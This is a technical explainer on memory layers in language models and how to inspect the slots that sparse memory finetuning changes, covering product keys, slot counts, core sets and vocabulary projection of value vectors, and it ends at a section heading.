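# Reading what an updated memory slot stores from its key and value vectors

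## What a memory slot is and what an update changes in it

A memory layer is a part of a language model that looks up a few entries in a large trainable table. Each entry, or slot, has a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares the key with the current input to determine whether to read the slot. If it reads the slot, it adds the value vector, multiplied by a weight, to its output. A typical research model has about a million slots and reads roughly a hundred of them for each word. Engineers can therefore teach the model a new fact by changing a few hundred slots and leaving everything else as it was. Anyone who later wants to know what the model learned can look at those few hundred slots, but must still turn their contents into a statement that a person can check.

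### The parts of the model around the table

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for their smaller models and 128,000 for their largest in *Memory Layers at Scale*. The model turns each token into a vector of a thousand or more numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

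The layers of a standard transformer alternate. An attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each position on its own:

FFN(x) = W₂ · σ(W₁x)

Here x is the hidden state, W₁ and W₂ are large matrices of trained weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The computation is dense, meaning that every weight takes part in processing every token. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, attribute the risk of ordinary finetuning to this density, because changing any one weight can alter the model's behaviour on all future inputs.

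At the top of the stack, the output matrix turns the final hidden state h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, writes this step as

z = Uh + b

where U has one row for each token and b is a constant offset. A token scores high when its row points in the same direction as h. The model then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream can reach the output only by changing h, and this makes U the natural dictionary for anyone who wants to translate a vector into words.

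### The lookup, step by step

A memory layer replaces a feed-forward layer or works beside one. In the original design (Lample, Sablayrolles et al., 2019, *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*), the model adds the lookup result to the residual stream where it would have added FFN(x).

The layer multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix to obtain a query q. It takes the inner product of q with the keys and keeps only the k slots that match best, commonly 32. A softmax then turns the match scores of these k slots into retrieval weights, which are positive and sum to one:

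sᵢ = exp(q · keyᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · keyⱼ), with j running over the retrieved slots

The result of the lookup is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

y = Σᵢ sᵢ vᵢ

If k = 2 and the two best keys score 2.0 and 1.0, their slots get retrieval weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A third slot with a score of 0.9 contributes nothing, even though its score is only 0.1 below the second.

Attention uses nearly the same arithmetic, but it computes keys and values from each input. In a memory layer, the keys and values are trained parameters that stay the same from one input to the next, so a researcher can examine them without running the model.

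Most memory layers run several parallel lookups, called heads. In the design of Lample and colleagues, each head has its own query and its own keys, but all heads share the same value vectors, so with four heads each value vector has four keys. They observed that two heads rarely select the same slots for the same input. With four heads and 32 reads per head, the layer makes 128 reads per token.

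### Product keys

Comparing a query with a million keys at every token would be far too slow, so Lample and colleagues store two tables of half-keys instead of the full keys. Each half-key is half as long as a query, and each pair of one half-key from the first table and one from the second represents a slot. With 1,024 half-keys in each table, there are 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 slots. If an implementation numbers the slots row by row from zero, half-key 700 of the first table and half-key 12 of the second address slot 700 × 1,024 + 12 = 716,812.

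To search, the layer splits the query into two halves and scores each half against its own table. A slot's score is the sum of its two half-scores. If k is 2 and the best half-scores are 2.0 and 0.5 in the first table and 1.5 and 1.0 in the second, the four candidate slots score 3.5, 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5, and the layer keeps the first two.

The shortcut finds the exact top k slots. If a half-key is not among the k best in its table, at least k others score higher, and pairing each of those with the same half-key from the other table gives a slot with a higher total. So no slot that uses the weaker half-key can be in the overall top k. With k = 32, the layer scores 2,048 half-keys and then compares 32 × 32 = 1,024 sums. Lample and colleagues estimate that this reduces the work by a factor of about a thousand for a table of this size.

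Each half-key belongs to 1,024 slots, so training one would shift the addresses of all of them. Training a value vector doesn't have this effect, because each value vector belongs to only one slot.

Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, describe a version of product-key memory that rewrites its slots while the model is in use as well as during training, so the table has no single final state to inspect.

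### The Memory+ layer

Berges and colleagues scaled the design up and changed it in ways that matter for anyone who opens the table. Their improved layer, Memory+, does not send the weighted sum y straight into the residual stream. It computes

output = (y ⊙ silu(xW₁))W₂

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and silu(z) = z · sigmoid(z). W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices belonging to the memory layer, not those of the feed-forward layer above. The factor silu(xW₁) is the gate. It depends on the current hidden state, and it scales each coordinate of y separately: silu returns almost z itself for large positive z, almost zero for large negative z, and a small negative number in between. W₂ then maps the gated vector to the width of the residual stream.

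Memory+ also places memory layers at three depths, and all three share one pool of values. Berges and colleagues found that performance improved with up to about three memory layers and then fell, because each one replaced a dense feed-forward layer.

The benefits were largest on factual questions. On the TriviaQA question set, a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters reached an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 32.6. The same model with Memory+ reached 42.9 with a million values and 62.1 with 64 million. These gains are a good reason to expect that slots hold facts, but they don't show that any single slot holds any single fact, because a larger table would produce the same gains if every fact were spread over hundreds of slots.

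### Sparse memory finetuning

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) present a method, sparse memory finetuning, that trains only the slots that a batch of text reads much more than ordinary text does. If a token reads only 128 slots, an update could instead train every slot that the text reads, but they found that this still caused the model to forget. Some of those slots serve general purposes, such as helping to predict grammar.

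For each batch the procedure counts how often the layer reads each slot. It then ranks the slots by TF-IDF, a measure that search engines use to find words characteristic of a document:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] · log[(|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) is the number of times the batch reads slot i, |B| is the number of background batches, and n(i) is the number of those that read slot i at least once. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 random batches of DCLM, a public pretraining corpus, as background. Each training step updates only the t slots with the highest scores. Every retrieved slot still contributes to the model's prediction, because the restriction applies only to the gradient, the signal that determines which way training moves each number.

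An invented example shows how strongly the second factor affects the score. Suppose the current batch makes 524,288 reads and there are 1,000 background batches. A slot that gets 600 of those reads and is read by only 2 background batches scores about 0.0066 (using natural logarithms). A slot that gets 3,000 reads but is read by 900 background batches scores about 0.0006, less than a tenth as much. A slot that all 1,000 background batches read scores exactly zero, however often the current batch reads it.

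Goyal and colleagues proposed scoring each slot instead by its contribution to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the batch's distribution of reads and the background distribution.

Lin and colleagues tested sparse memory finetuning on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, in which a single memory layer with a million slots replaced the feed-forward layer at position 12 of 22. They rewrote 1,000 TriviaQA questions as statements and taught the model one fact per training step, filling each batch with paraphrases of that fact. Training 500 slots per batch was enough. They then measured forgetting by the drop in F1 on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions. F1 fell by 89% after full finetuning, which trains every weight, and by 71% after LoRA, a common method that trains small matrices added to the existing weights. It fell by 11% after sparse memory finetuning, which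 taught the model the new facts equally well.

The comparison is uneven because the sparse runs used plain gradient descent (SGD) and the other two used the optimizer AdamW. Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method also caused less forgetting when all three used AdamW, and that switching the two baselines to SGD reduced both their forgetting and their learning. The ordering therefore seems reliable, though the exact size of the gap is not. Ranking slots by raw read counts instead of TF-IDF taught the facts about as well but hurt performance on other tasks more, and the difference widened when only 50 slots were trained. Using the TriviaQA reads themselves as background also produced significantly more forgetting.

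The gains were smaller in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which added memory layers to an already trained model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and trained it on medical exam questions. Accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 with LoRA and 5.4 with full finetuning. Both measures of forgetting stayed within about one point of the original model, whereas TriviaQA accuracy fell by 6 points with LoRA and 9 with full finetuning.

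### What is different after the update

These experiments change only the value vectors and keep the keys, the query matrix and the rest of the model fixed. The one minor exception is a variant by Gupta and colleagues that also trains a scaling factor for each memory layer. In a model with a single memory layer, nothing below that layer changes, so a given text still produces the same queries and retrieves the same slots with the same weights, and only what those slots add to the residual stream changes. In a model with several memory layers, a changed value in a lower layer alters the residual stream and therefore the queries in higher layers, which may then retrieve different slots or weight them differently.

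The changed set is all the slots whose value vectors differ before and after the update. It can be much larger than t because the procedure picks a new top t for every batch, and the changed set of a whole run is the union of these choices. Gupta and colleagues trained at most 1,536 of 49,152 slots on any one step, but any of the 49,152 could change over the full run. Under AdamW, a slot can also keep changing after its gradient has dropped to zero, because of momentum from earlier steps and weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. An inspector should therefore compare the tables from before and after the update rather than rely on a log of which slots the procedure selected.

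### Locating a change and understanding it

Locating a change means producing the changed set, a list of slot numbers, which we can do exactly and without interpretation by subtracting one table from the other. To understand the change, we must be able to say what the slots now contribute, on which inputs the model reads them, and how they affect its output.

Knowing when a model reads a slot does not establish what the slot stores. In *The Continual Learning Problem*, a blog post about the method, Jessy Lin (2025) imagines a model that reads slots 53, 6111 and 9235 after the words "Barack Obama was", and remarks that it is natural to think of these slots as storing something about Obama. But some of them may only help to predict which word tends to follow "was". The evidence so far is thin. Lin and colleagues displayed where in a sentence the trainable slots occur and found that they often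 line up with the boundaries of names, but Lin calls this analysis "very basic" and leaves more thorough work to others. A slot that is active at the end of a name might hold a fact about the name's bearer, or something that applies to names in general.

In Wu's experiment, we know exactly which table rows changed but understand very little about the change. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has a built-in table of 320 million rows. A fixed hash function, rather than product keys, computes the row numbers from the last two or three tokens, so anyone can work out in advance which rows a text will read. Wu trained the model on word inflection in seven languages, one after another, changing only the 666,747 rows (0.21% of the table) that the training texts addressed.

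None of the seven tasks involved mathematics or programming, but the final hidden states on general mathematics problems moved by 26% relative to their original size, and those on programming problems by 15%. Most of this shift came with the first language and did not grow afterwards. The model's behaviour on these problems stayed almost the same: it still solved every programming problem it had solved before, and its loss on mathematics fell slightly. The list of changed rows was complete, but it did not indicate that the hidden states would shift by as much as a quarter, and the size of that shift was a poor guide to the effect on the answers. The list does support one firm conclusion, which Wu derives from the design: if a text reads no changed row at any position, the model processes it exactly as before. All the figures come from a single training run.

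The three studies differ enough in their settings that slot counts from one do not carry over to another.

| | Lin and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory tables | one, at layer 12 of 22 | three separate, at layers 6, 12 and 18 | one, at layer 2 of 48 |
| Slots | about 1 million | 16,384 per table | 320,001,536 |
| How a token finds its slots | product keys | product keys | hash of the last two or three tokens |
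| Reads per token | 128 | 64 per table | 16 |
| Slots trained | top 500 per batch for facts, top 10,000 for documents | top 512 per table and batch | all rows the task's texts address, 51,018 to 149,809 per task |

An inspection starts from the exact part and works towards the uncertain one:

1. Compare the tables before and after the update, and count the changed set.
2. Multiply the value vectors by the output matrix to see which tokens they raise or lower. This is the vocabulary projection.
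3. Repeat this with the value difference, the new value vector minus the old one, because a slot usually had some content before the update.
4. Collect trigger examples, the inputs on which the model retrieves the slot.
5. Restore or erase the changed values and check whether the model's answers change as the reading predicts.
6. Have a person or a language model write an explanation of the changed set, and test it on inputs that played no part in writing it.

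Researchers developed much of this procedure on dense feed-forward layers, which can be read as a kind of key-value memory. Results from those layers apply to memory slots only by analogy.

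## Counting the slots that one new fact touches

The length of the list of changed slots largely determines how long the rest of the inspection will take. Describing this length as "the number of slots that a fact occupies" is ambiguous, because that phrase could refer to at least five different numbers. For the same fact in the same model, they can range from 25 or fewer to tens of thousands.

### Five different counts

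All five counts use the table before the update, the table after it, and a read log of the slots that the layer retrieves. Goyal and colleagues build their log with a forward hook, a small function that runs whenever the layer runs and counts how often the batch retrieves each slot. Batch totals are enough to choose slots for training, but the core set requires a separate list for each text, so an inspector should also log the text and the token position. The log should leave out padding, the filler tokens that bring all texts in a batch to the same length, as Lin and colleagues do.

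In the table below, R(x) stands for the set of slots that the layer reads anywhere in text x.

| Count | How to compute it | Result for one fact in the model of Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Slots read | Combine R(x) for all texts in the batch | roughly 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Slots selected | Take the t slots with the highest TF-IDF scores | 500 |
| Slots materially changed | Count the value vectors that moved by more than a chosen threshold | not reported; at most 500 per step under plain SGD |
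| Core set | Keep the slots that appear in R(x) for every paraphrase and for the test question | typically 100 to 500 |
| Smallest sufficient set | Find the fewest changed slots that still give the right answer | not measured directly; training 25 to 100 slots was enough for three facts |

Lin and colleagues give only an order of magnitude for the first row, and the multiplication printed beside it wrongly gives 32 slots times 4 heads as 1,024 reads per token instead of 128. They may have used the number of candidate pairs that one head compares, which is 32 × 32 = 1,024. The error should not affect the core sets, which come from the recorded reads.

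Counting material changes requires a threshold. A natural measure is the length of the value difference relative to the old value vector:

rᵢ = ‖vᵢ(after) − vᵢ(before)‖ / ‖vᵢ(before)‖

After plain SGD, an inspector can count every slot where r is above zero, because untrained slots stay exactly as they were. After AdamW, this count can be far too high, because weight decay also shrinks rows that the procedure never selected. Gupta and colleagues used AdamW for three passes over 60,000 examples in batches of 16, or 11,250 steps, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0005 and then declined along a cosine curve. With a weight decay of 0.01, a common setting, such a run would shrink every row by nearly 3%, so the count would include the entire table. Weight decay shortens a vector without changing its direction, so an inspector can recognise these rows and set the threshold above their r values.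 Saving the tables in a 16-bit format can make the count too low, because rounding can erase small changes.

The smallest sufficient set is the only one of the five that requires new runs of the updated model. In a model with a single memory layer, a changed slot can affect the answer only if the model reads it while processing the question or producing the answer, so the search can start from the changed slots in R(question). The inspector ranks these, for example by retrieval weight times the length of the value difference, copies the new values of the top n into the old table and asks the question. If the starting list has 300 slots, about nine runs are enough to find a small n that works. This n is an upper limit on the size of the smallest set, because a different choice of slots might work with fewer, and 300 slots have too many subsets to test them all.

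An invented example shows how the counts can differ. One paraphrase reads slots 1 to 6, another reads slots 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, and the question reads slots 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10. The batch reads nine slots in total, and the core set is slots 1 and 2. If nearly all text reads slot 1, TF-IDF ranks it low and, with a budget of four, selects slots 2, 3, 4 and 7. If slot 3 barely changes, three slots change materially.

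The question reads slots 2, 4 and 7, and slots 4 and 7 might be enough to produce the right answer without slot 2. Slots 4 and 7 are not in the core set because only one paraphrase reads each of them, so the core set can miss slots that carry the answer. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' requirement for learning, which is that the training batch must read at least one trainable slot that the question also reads. A slot that the question shares with a single paraphrase meets this requirement.

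### Core sets in the TriviaQA experiment

Lin and colleagues introduced the core set to estimate how many slots a fact is spread over, and so how many an update may need to train. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter model from their TriviaQA experiment. Different paraphrases of a fact read different slots. The slots common to all of them and to the question, they reasoned, should represent the meaning that the sentences share. Core sets typically contained around 100 to 500 slots. The paper displays three facts in detail:

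| What the question asks for | Answer | Slots in the core set | Trained slots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban over a drugs test | 4 years | 477 | 25 |
| Name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* | Vienna | 169 | 25 |
| First US-born winner of golf's British Open | Walter Hagen | 193 | 100 |

Lin and colleagues add that for most questions the number needed was much smaller than the core set.

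The last column gives the smallest training budget t with which the model learned to answer the question, which is not necessarily the size of the smallest sufficient set. The paper's sweep tried budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 slots. If the column comes from this sweep, as its values suggest, then 25 was the lowest budget tried, and the first two facts might need anywhere from 1 to 25 slots. The Hagen fact would need between 51 and 100, provided that a larger budget never does worse than a smaller one. A higher learning rate may also reduce the number of slots needed, because it moves each slot further.

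TF-IDF picks the 25 slots without access to the question, so some of them may lie outside the core set, and the model may not read others at all when answering it. Dividing 25 by 477 therefore doesn't show that 5% of the core set holds the length of the ban. The finding that a budget of 500 was enough for the best performance concerns the average over 1,000 facts. A budget that is enough for one question can be too small for another, so a need for 25 slots doesn't conflict with that finding.

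The size of a core set depends on how many paraphrases were used to find it, because adding a paraphrase can only remove slots. If each paraphrase has a 90% chance of reading a given slot, independently of the others, then on average 73% of such slots remain after three paraphrases, 35% after ten and 0.1% after 64. An inspector who reports a core set should therefore also report the number of paraphrases.

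A more serious problem is that a core set may include slots that have little to do with the fact, because reads are far from random. A 15-token sentence makes at most 1,920 reads. If these fell at random over a million slots, two such sentences would share three or four slots, and four sentences would almost never share any. But many models place a fixed start token before every text. Nothing precedes this token, so its hidden state never changes and it always reads the same slots, up to 128 of them. An inspector who logs that position adds those slots to every core set. Similarly, two of the displayed paraphrases about Smith-de Bruin begin with her name followed by "was". A model that processes text from left to right must read identical slots for both sentences up to that point.

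Three comparisons would show how much of a core set is specific to the fact:

- Remove every slot that a large share of the background batches also read.
- Intersect the paraphrases of the fact with a question about something unrelated. The size of this set shows how many slots would be shared anyway.
- Intersect them with a different question about the same person, such as where Smith-de Bruin was born. Slots that remain probably belong to the name and not to the ban.

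Lin and colleagues compare the core set with the 100 slots that TF-IDF ranks highest. They shade each token by how many of its reads belong to each set, and the two shadings generally match. They take this as a qualitative sign that TF-IDF finds the important slots without seeing the question. But the shadings show only where each set is read, and two sets can have equally many reads at a token without sharing any slots. The same read log could be used to count the shared slots. For the Smith-de Bruin fact, there could be at most 100 among the 477 core slots, or 21%.

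The range of 100 to 500 also comes from one model. Gupta et al. and Goyal et al. added memory layers to a smaller model but did not report core sets for it.

### When paraphrases do not share slots

Product keys make a core set possible because similar hidden states produce similar queries, which can retrieve the same slots. A table that finds its rows by hashing the last few tokens, like the one in Wu's model, does not work this way. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a system that writes facts about individual users into a hashed table. A fact written once carries over to a paraphrase only if the paraphrase ends in the same tokens, so the system writes the fact again for every phrasing that the engineers anticipate. With these repeated writes, it scored 22 percentage points above the competing memory systems on paraphrases. A model with such a table can therefore recall a fact reliably even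 if the fact's core set is empty, and the number of changed rows depends on how many phrasings the engineers anticipated.

*User as Engram* also shows why the smallest sufficient set depends on how the answer is scored. One version of the system beat every retrieval method in the comparison when answers were scored by word overlap with the correct answer, but two retrieval methods scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher than it when a language model judged the answers. The system often produced the right first token and then continued badly, and word overlap gave too much weight to that token. A few slots might likewise be enough to produce "Walter" but not "Walter Hagen", so an inspector should test for the complete answer.

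### An older count from dense layers

Earlier research on dense feed-forward layers found a much smaller number. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) searched for the neurons that express a fact in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. A neuron here is one coordinate of the inner vector σ(W₁x), with its own input weights and output vector, much as a slot has a key and a value. The version of BERT they studied has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total.

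For each fact, they took several prompts with the answer left blank, about nine on average. They then scored every neuron on every prompt by its attribution:

Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the correct answer. The integral adds up the change in P as the activation rises from zero to w̄. Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score, then narrowed these to the ones shared by more than a certain percentage of the prompts. This is a looser version of the core-set rule. An inspector of memory slots could use it so that a slot would not drop out just because one unusual paraphrase fails to read it.

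The procedure found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. This figure does not measure how widely BERT spreads a fact, because the researchers largely fixed it in advance. For each relation, such as "capital of", they adjusted the required percentage of prompts until the average count fell between 2 and 5. When they set the identified neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by only 29% on average, which suggests that other parts of the model also supported the answer.

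Their comparison with a simpler method tells us more about core sets. The simpler method ranked neurons by activation alone and found nearly as many per fact, but the neurons were very different:

| | Ranked by attribution | Ranked by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
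| Fall in the probability of the correct answer when set to zero | 29.03% | 1.47% |

Almost half of the neurons in a typical activation-based set also appeared for a fact with a different relation, and removing the set had almost no effect. The core set of Lin and colleagues resembles the activation-based method because it records which slots the model reads but not how much each one contributes to the answer. The result for dense layers is only an analogy, since every neuron in them takes part in every computation. Still, it is a good reason to make the comparisons above before treating a core set as the place where a fact is stored.

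*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024), a later paper on dense layers, also assumes that a fact has the same neurons whether a question asks for it directly or requires it as a step in reasoning. Building a core set from one direct question requires a similar assumption. This is easy to check with memory slots by logging the reads for a question that uses the fact indirectly and counting how many of the core slots are still read.

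### From one fact to a thousand

When an update teaches many facts, the changed set grows and some facts begin to select the same slots. Suppose the memory table has 1,048,576 slots and each fact selects 500 of them. The maximum size of the changed set is then 500 times the number of facts. The last two columns show what to expect if each fact selected its slots at random.

| Facts | Largest possible changed set | Share of the table | Distinct slots under random selection | Share of those that two or more facts select |
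|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.05% | 500 | none |
| 100 | 50,000 | 4.8% | about 48,800 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 48% | about 398,000 | 22% |

The limits assume that a fact selects the same slots every time the model trains on it. This holds in a model with one memory layer if the batch repeats exactly. New paraphrases can select new slots and raise the limit.

At 500 slots per fact, the table has room for 2,097 facts with no slots in common, and the next fact must reuse at least one. At 25 slots per fact, the limit is 41,943 facts. Overlap will almost certainly begin much earlier than either limit. Facts about the same person or with the same relation probably read many of the same slots, so the 22% for 1,000 facts is more likely to be too low than too high. Dai and colleagues found the same tendency in BERT's dense layers, where facts with the same relation shared far more neurons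 than facts with different relations. Someone inspecting a slot from a changed set of this size may therefore find traces of several facts in it.

Documents fill the table much sooner than single facts do. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the same kind of model on Wikipedia documents cited for 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They split the documents into 1,824 passages and filled each batch with synthetic rewrites of one passage. Because a passage contains more information than a single fact, they raised the budget from 500 to 10,000 slots. At that budget, the table has room for only 104 passages before two must share a slot. Over all 1,824 passages, the procedure selects slots 18.2 million times, an average of 17 times per slot. We cannot convert the larger budget into slots per fact because Lin and colleagues do not count the facts in a passage.

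### From one step to a whole run

Reports of sparse updates often give the number of slots trained on a single step, which can make the finished update look much smaller than it is. Gupta and colleagues limit each step to 1,536 rows, which is 3.1% of their tables, or about 1.38 million numbers, compared with about 44 million that may change over the run. If no row were selected twice, 32 steps would cover every row, and the run has 11,250 steps. If every step selects the full 1,536 rows, the run makes 17.3 million selections, an average of 352 per row.

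The changed set could still be small if the procedure kept choosing the same rows. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may happen with their KL rule, which favours the slots that a batch reads most heavily, while TF-IDF chooses more broadly. They offer this as a possible reason why the KL rule led to TriviaQA accuracy 2.2 percentage points lower than TF-IDF did in one variant of their model. If they are right, two runs with the same budget per step could change very different numbers of rows. They do not report how many rows changed under either rule, although these could be counted from the saved tables.

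To tell which training example changed which row, the inspector needs a record of the rows selected on each step, because this cannot be determined from the tables from before and after the run. At four bytes per row number, the 17.3 million selections would take up only about 69 megabytes, so engineers who expect an inspection have little reason not to keep the record.

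## Reading a value vector as a list of words

The vocabulary projection turns the numbers in a value vector, which a reader can't interpret directly, into a sorted list of tokens. It needs only the weights, so an inspector can do it without running the model. It needs little adjustment for dense feed-forward layers. In a memory layer with a gate, however, the same slot can produce different lists on different inputs, so the inspector must first decide which gate values to use.

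### The procedure for a dense layer

A dense feed-forward layer adds up the output vectors of its neurons, each multiplied by the neuron's current activation. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated the neurons' input weights as keys and their output vectors as values, and projected the values onto the vocabulary. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, then derived how a single value affects the prediction. If a neuron with activation m adds m·v to the hidden state, the score of token w changes by m(u_w · v), where u_w is the token's row in the output matrix U. The activation is the same for all tokens, so the order of the tokens depends only on

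r = Uv

In practice, the inspector should:

1. Adjust v for the normalisation step that most models apply just before the output matrix. This means multiplying v, coordinate by coordinate, by the learned weights of that step. If the step also centres its input, subtract the mean of v first.
2. Multiply the result by U.
3. Sort the tokens and keep about 30 from each end of the list.
4. Do the same for random vectors with the same mean and spread, to see how meaningful a meaningless list can look.

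A value vector raises the tokens at the top of its list when the activation is positive. Some dense neurons also take negative activations, which raise the tokens at the bottom instead. Retrieval weights in a memory layer are always positive, so without a gate the raised tokens are always at the top. The bottom is still worth reading, because an update that corrects an old fact may lower the old answer as well as raise the new one. But Geva and colleagues found that dense layers build their predictions mainly by raising tokens.

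### What the lists contained in dense layers

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 value vectors per layer. They compared the top token in each value's list with the word that came next in the key's top trigger example, the training text on which the neuron was most active. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the agreement rose quickly, but only to 3.5% at most. That is still thousands of times better than the 0.0004% expected from guessing at random from the model's vocabulary of about 268,000 words.

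This test is strict, since it compares one word with one example. The researchers also selected the 100 values that gave the highest probability to their top token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16, and checked 50 trigger examples for each. For 46 of these values, at least one example continued with the top token. The number of matches varied widely. The top token of one value in layer 15 was "each", and 34 of its 50 examples continued with that word. Only two examples matched for a value in layer 12 whose top token was "jail".

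In the 2022 study, Geva and colleagues tested whether people could recognise themes in the lists. They sampled ten value vectors from each layer of the same kind of Wikipedia model and of the 12-layer GPT-2. Graduate students in language processing read the top 30 tokens of each list, looked for patterns that covered at least four tokens, and described them. One GPT-2 vector, for instance, produced "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi".

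| Vector projected | Top tokens that fit a pattern, Wikipedia model | Top tokens that fit a pattern, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vector | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vector | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of a whole layer, without stopword patterns | 19.7% | 11.8% |

These percentages are shares of tokens, so they do not show that people could name 55% of the vectors. Annotators found an average of 1.5 patterns per value vector in the Wikipedia model and 1.1 in GPT-2, but they also found about 0.5 in random vectors, so people evidently see some patterns in noise. In the Wikipedia model, none of the patterns in random vectors were semantic or syntactic, so they were all lists of names. A list of surnames is therefore weak evidence that a slot holds a fact about a person, unless it includes the right surname.

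The two studies are consistent if vectors in the lower and middle layers often have a theme without predicting the next word. The memory layer of Lin and colleagues is at position 12 of 22, just past the middle. At that depth in the dense model, the vectors' agreement with the next word was still close to zero. By analogy, someone inspecting such a layer should expect a list of related words more often than the answer itself. Annotating one vector took 8.5 minutes on average, so annotating the 500 slots that Lin and colleagues train for a single fact would take about 71 hours.

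Reading vectors one at a time also reduces accuracy. In at least 68% of the cases Geva and colleagues examined, the top token of the whole layer's output was not the top token of any single value vector. A memory layer adds up far fewer vectors, commonly 128, but the same can happen. The inspector should therefore also project the sum of the changed slots' contributions at the position where the model answers. As the table shows, such sums tend to be harder to interpret than single vectors, but they are closer to what the layer does.

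### What the gate changes

The original memory layer of Lample and colleagues has no gate, so the dense procedure carries over directly. The Memory+ layer of Berges and colleagues also applies a gate and the matrix W₂. Writing g(x) for the gate silu(xW₁), we can split the layer's output into one term per slot, because both operations are linear in the values:

output = (Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ ⊙ g(x)) W₂ = Σᵢ sᵢ (vᵢ ⊙ g(x)) W₂

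The contribution of slot i to the residual stream is therefore sᵢ(vᵢ ⊙ g(x))W₂, and its effect on the score of token w is

zᵢ(w) = sᵢ Σⱼ gⱼ(x) · vᵢⱼ · a_wⱼ, with a_w = W₂u_w

The vector a_w represents the token in the coordinates of the value table. The inspector computes a_w once for every token. Each new gate then requires only one more matrix multiplication.

The raw value vector has not passed through W₂, so its coordinates are not those of the residual stream. If values and hidden states have the same width, a program can still compute Uv and print a list of tokens without an error, but that list has no known relation to what the slot does. Multiplying by W₂ alone is not enough either, because it leaves out the gate. The gate can even flip a coordinate's sign, though it then also shrinks the coordinate, since silu falls only to about −0.28. The retrieval weight sᵢ does not affect the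 order of a slot's scores, because it multiplies them all equally.

An invented slot with three coordinates shows how much the gate can matter. Let v = (2, 3, 1), and let W₂ leave its input unchanged. The four tokens have these rows in the output matrix:

- "cat": (1, 0, 0)
- "the": (0, 1, 0)
- "Austria": (0, 0, 1)
- "Vienna": (0.7, 0, 0.7)

Suppose the gate is (1, 0.1, 0.1) in a text about a pet and (0.1, 0.1, 2) in a text about geography. In the first text, the gated vector is (2 × 1, 3 × 0.1, 1 × 0.1) = (2, 0.3, 0.1). "Cat" scores 2, and "Vienna" scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 1.47.

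| Gate | "cat" | "the" | "Austria" | "Vienna" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw vector) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.10 | "the" |
| Text about a pet | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.47 | "cat" |
| Text about geography | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 1.54 | "Austria" |
| Average of the two gates | 1.10 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 1.51 | "Vienna" |

The same slot has four different top words. The raw vector is the most misleading because both gates nearly shut off its largest coordinate.

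### Which gate to use

To find out what a slot did in a particular text, the inspector should use the gate from the position where the model read the slot in that text. For a newly taught fact, a sensible place to start is the last token before the answer to a question that tests the fact. Other trigger examples can then show whether the list changes. If the gates point in nearly the same direction in all the examples, the slot effectively has one list, and the inspector can stop.

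Averaging the gate over many examples gives a single list of words. Before retrieval weights are applied, the scores are linear in the gate, so projecting under the average gate gives exactly the average of the scores under the separate gates. Weighting each gate by the slot's retrieval weight in that example gives the slot's average contribution, which is usually more useful. But an average can hide differences between examples. In the example above, "Vienna" came first under the average gate, although it came first in neither text. A report of an average list should therefore include how often its top words appear near the top under the individual gates.

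Each average should cover only one layer, because the three Memory+ layers compute their gates from different hidden states. A slot in their shared pool therefore needs a separate list for each layer that reads it. Three lists per slot would raise the annotation time for 500 slots from 71 hours to more than 200. Gupta and colleagues use a separate table for each layer, which avoids this complication.

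Because of the gate, the inspector also needs a control that dense layers do not require. If the gate lets only a few coordinates through, all slots read at that position may produce similar lists, whatever they store. The inspector can check this by projecting some unchanged slots under the same gate. Words that also rank high for those slots probably reflect the gate, the matrix W₂ or the output matrix.

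### The layers above the slot

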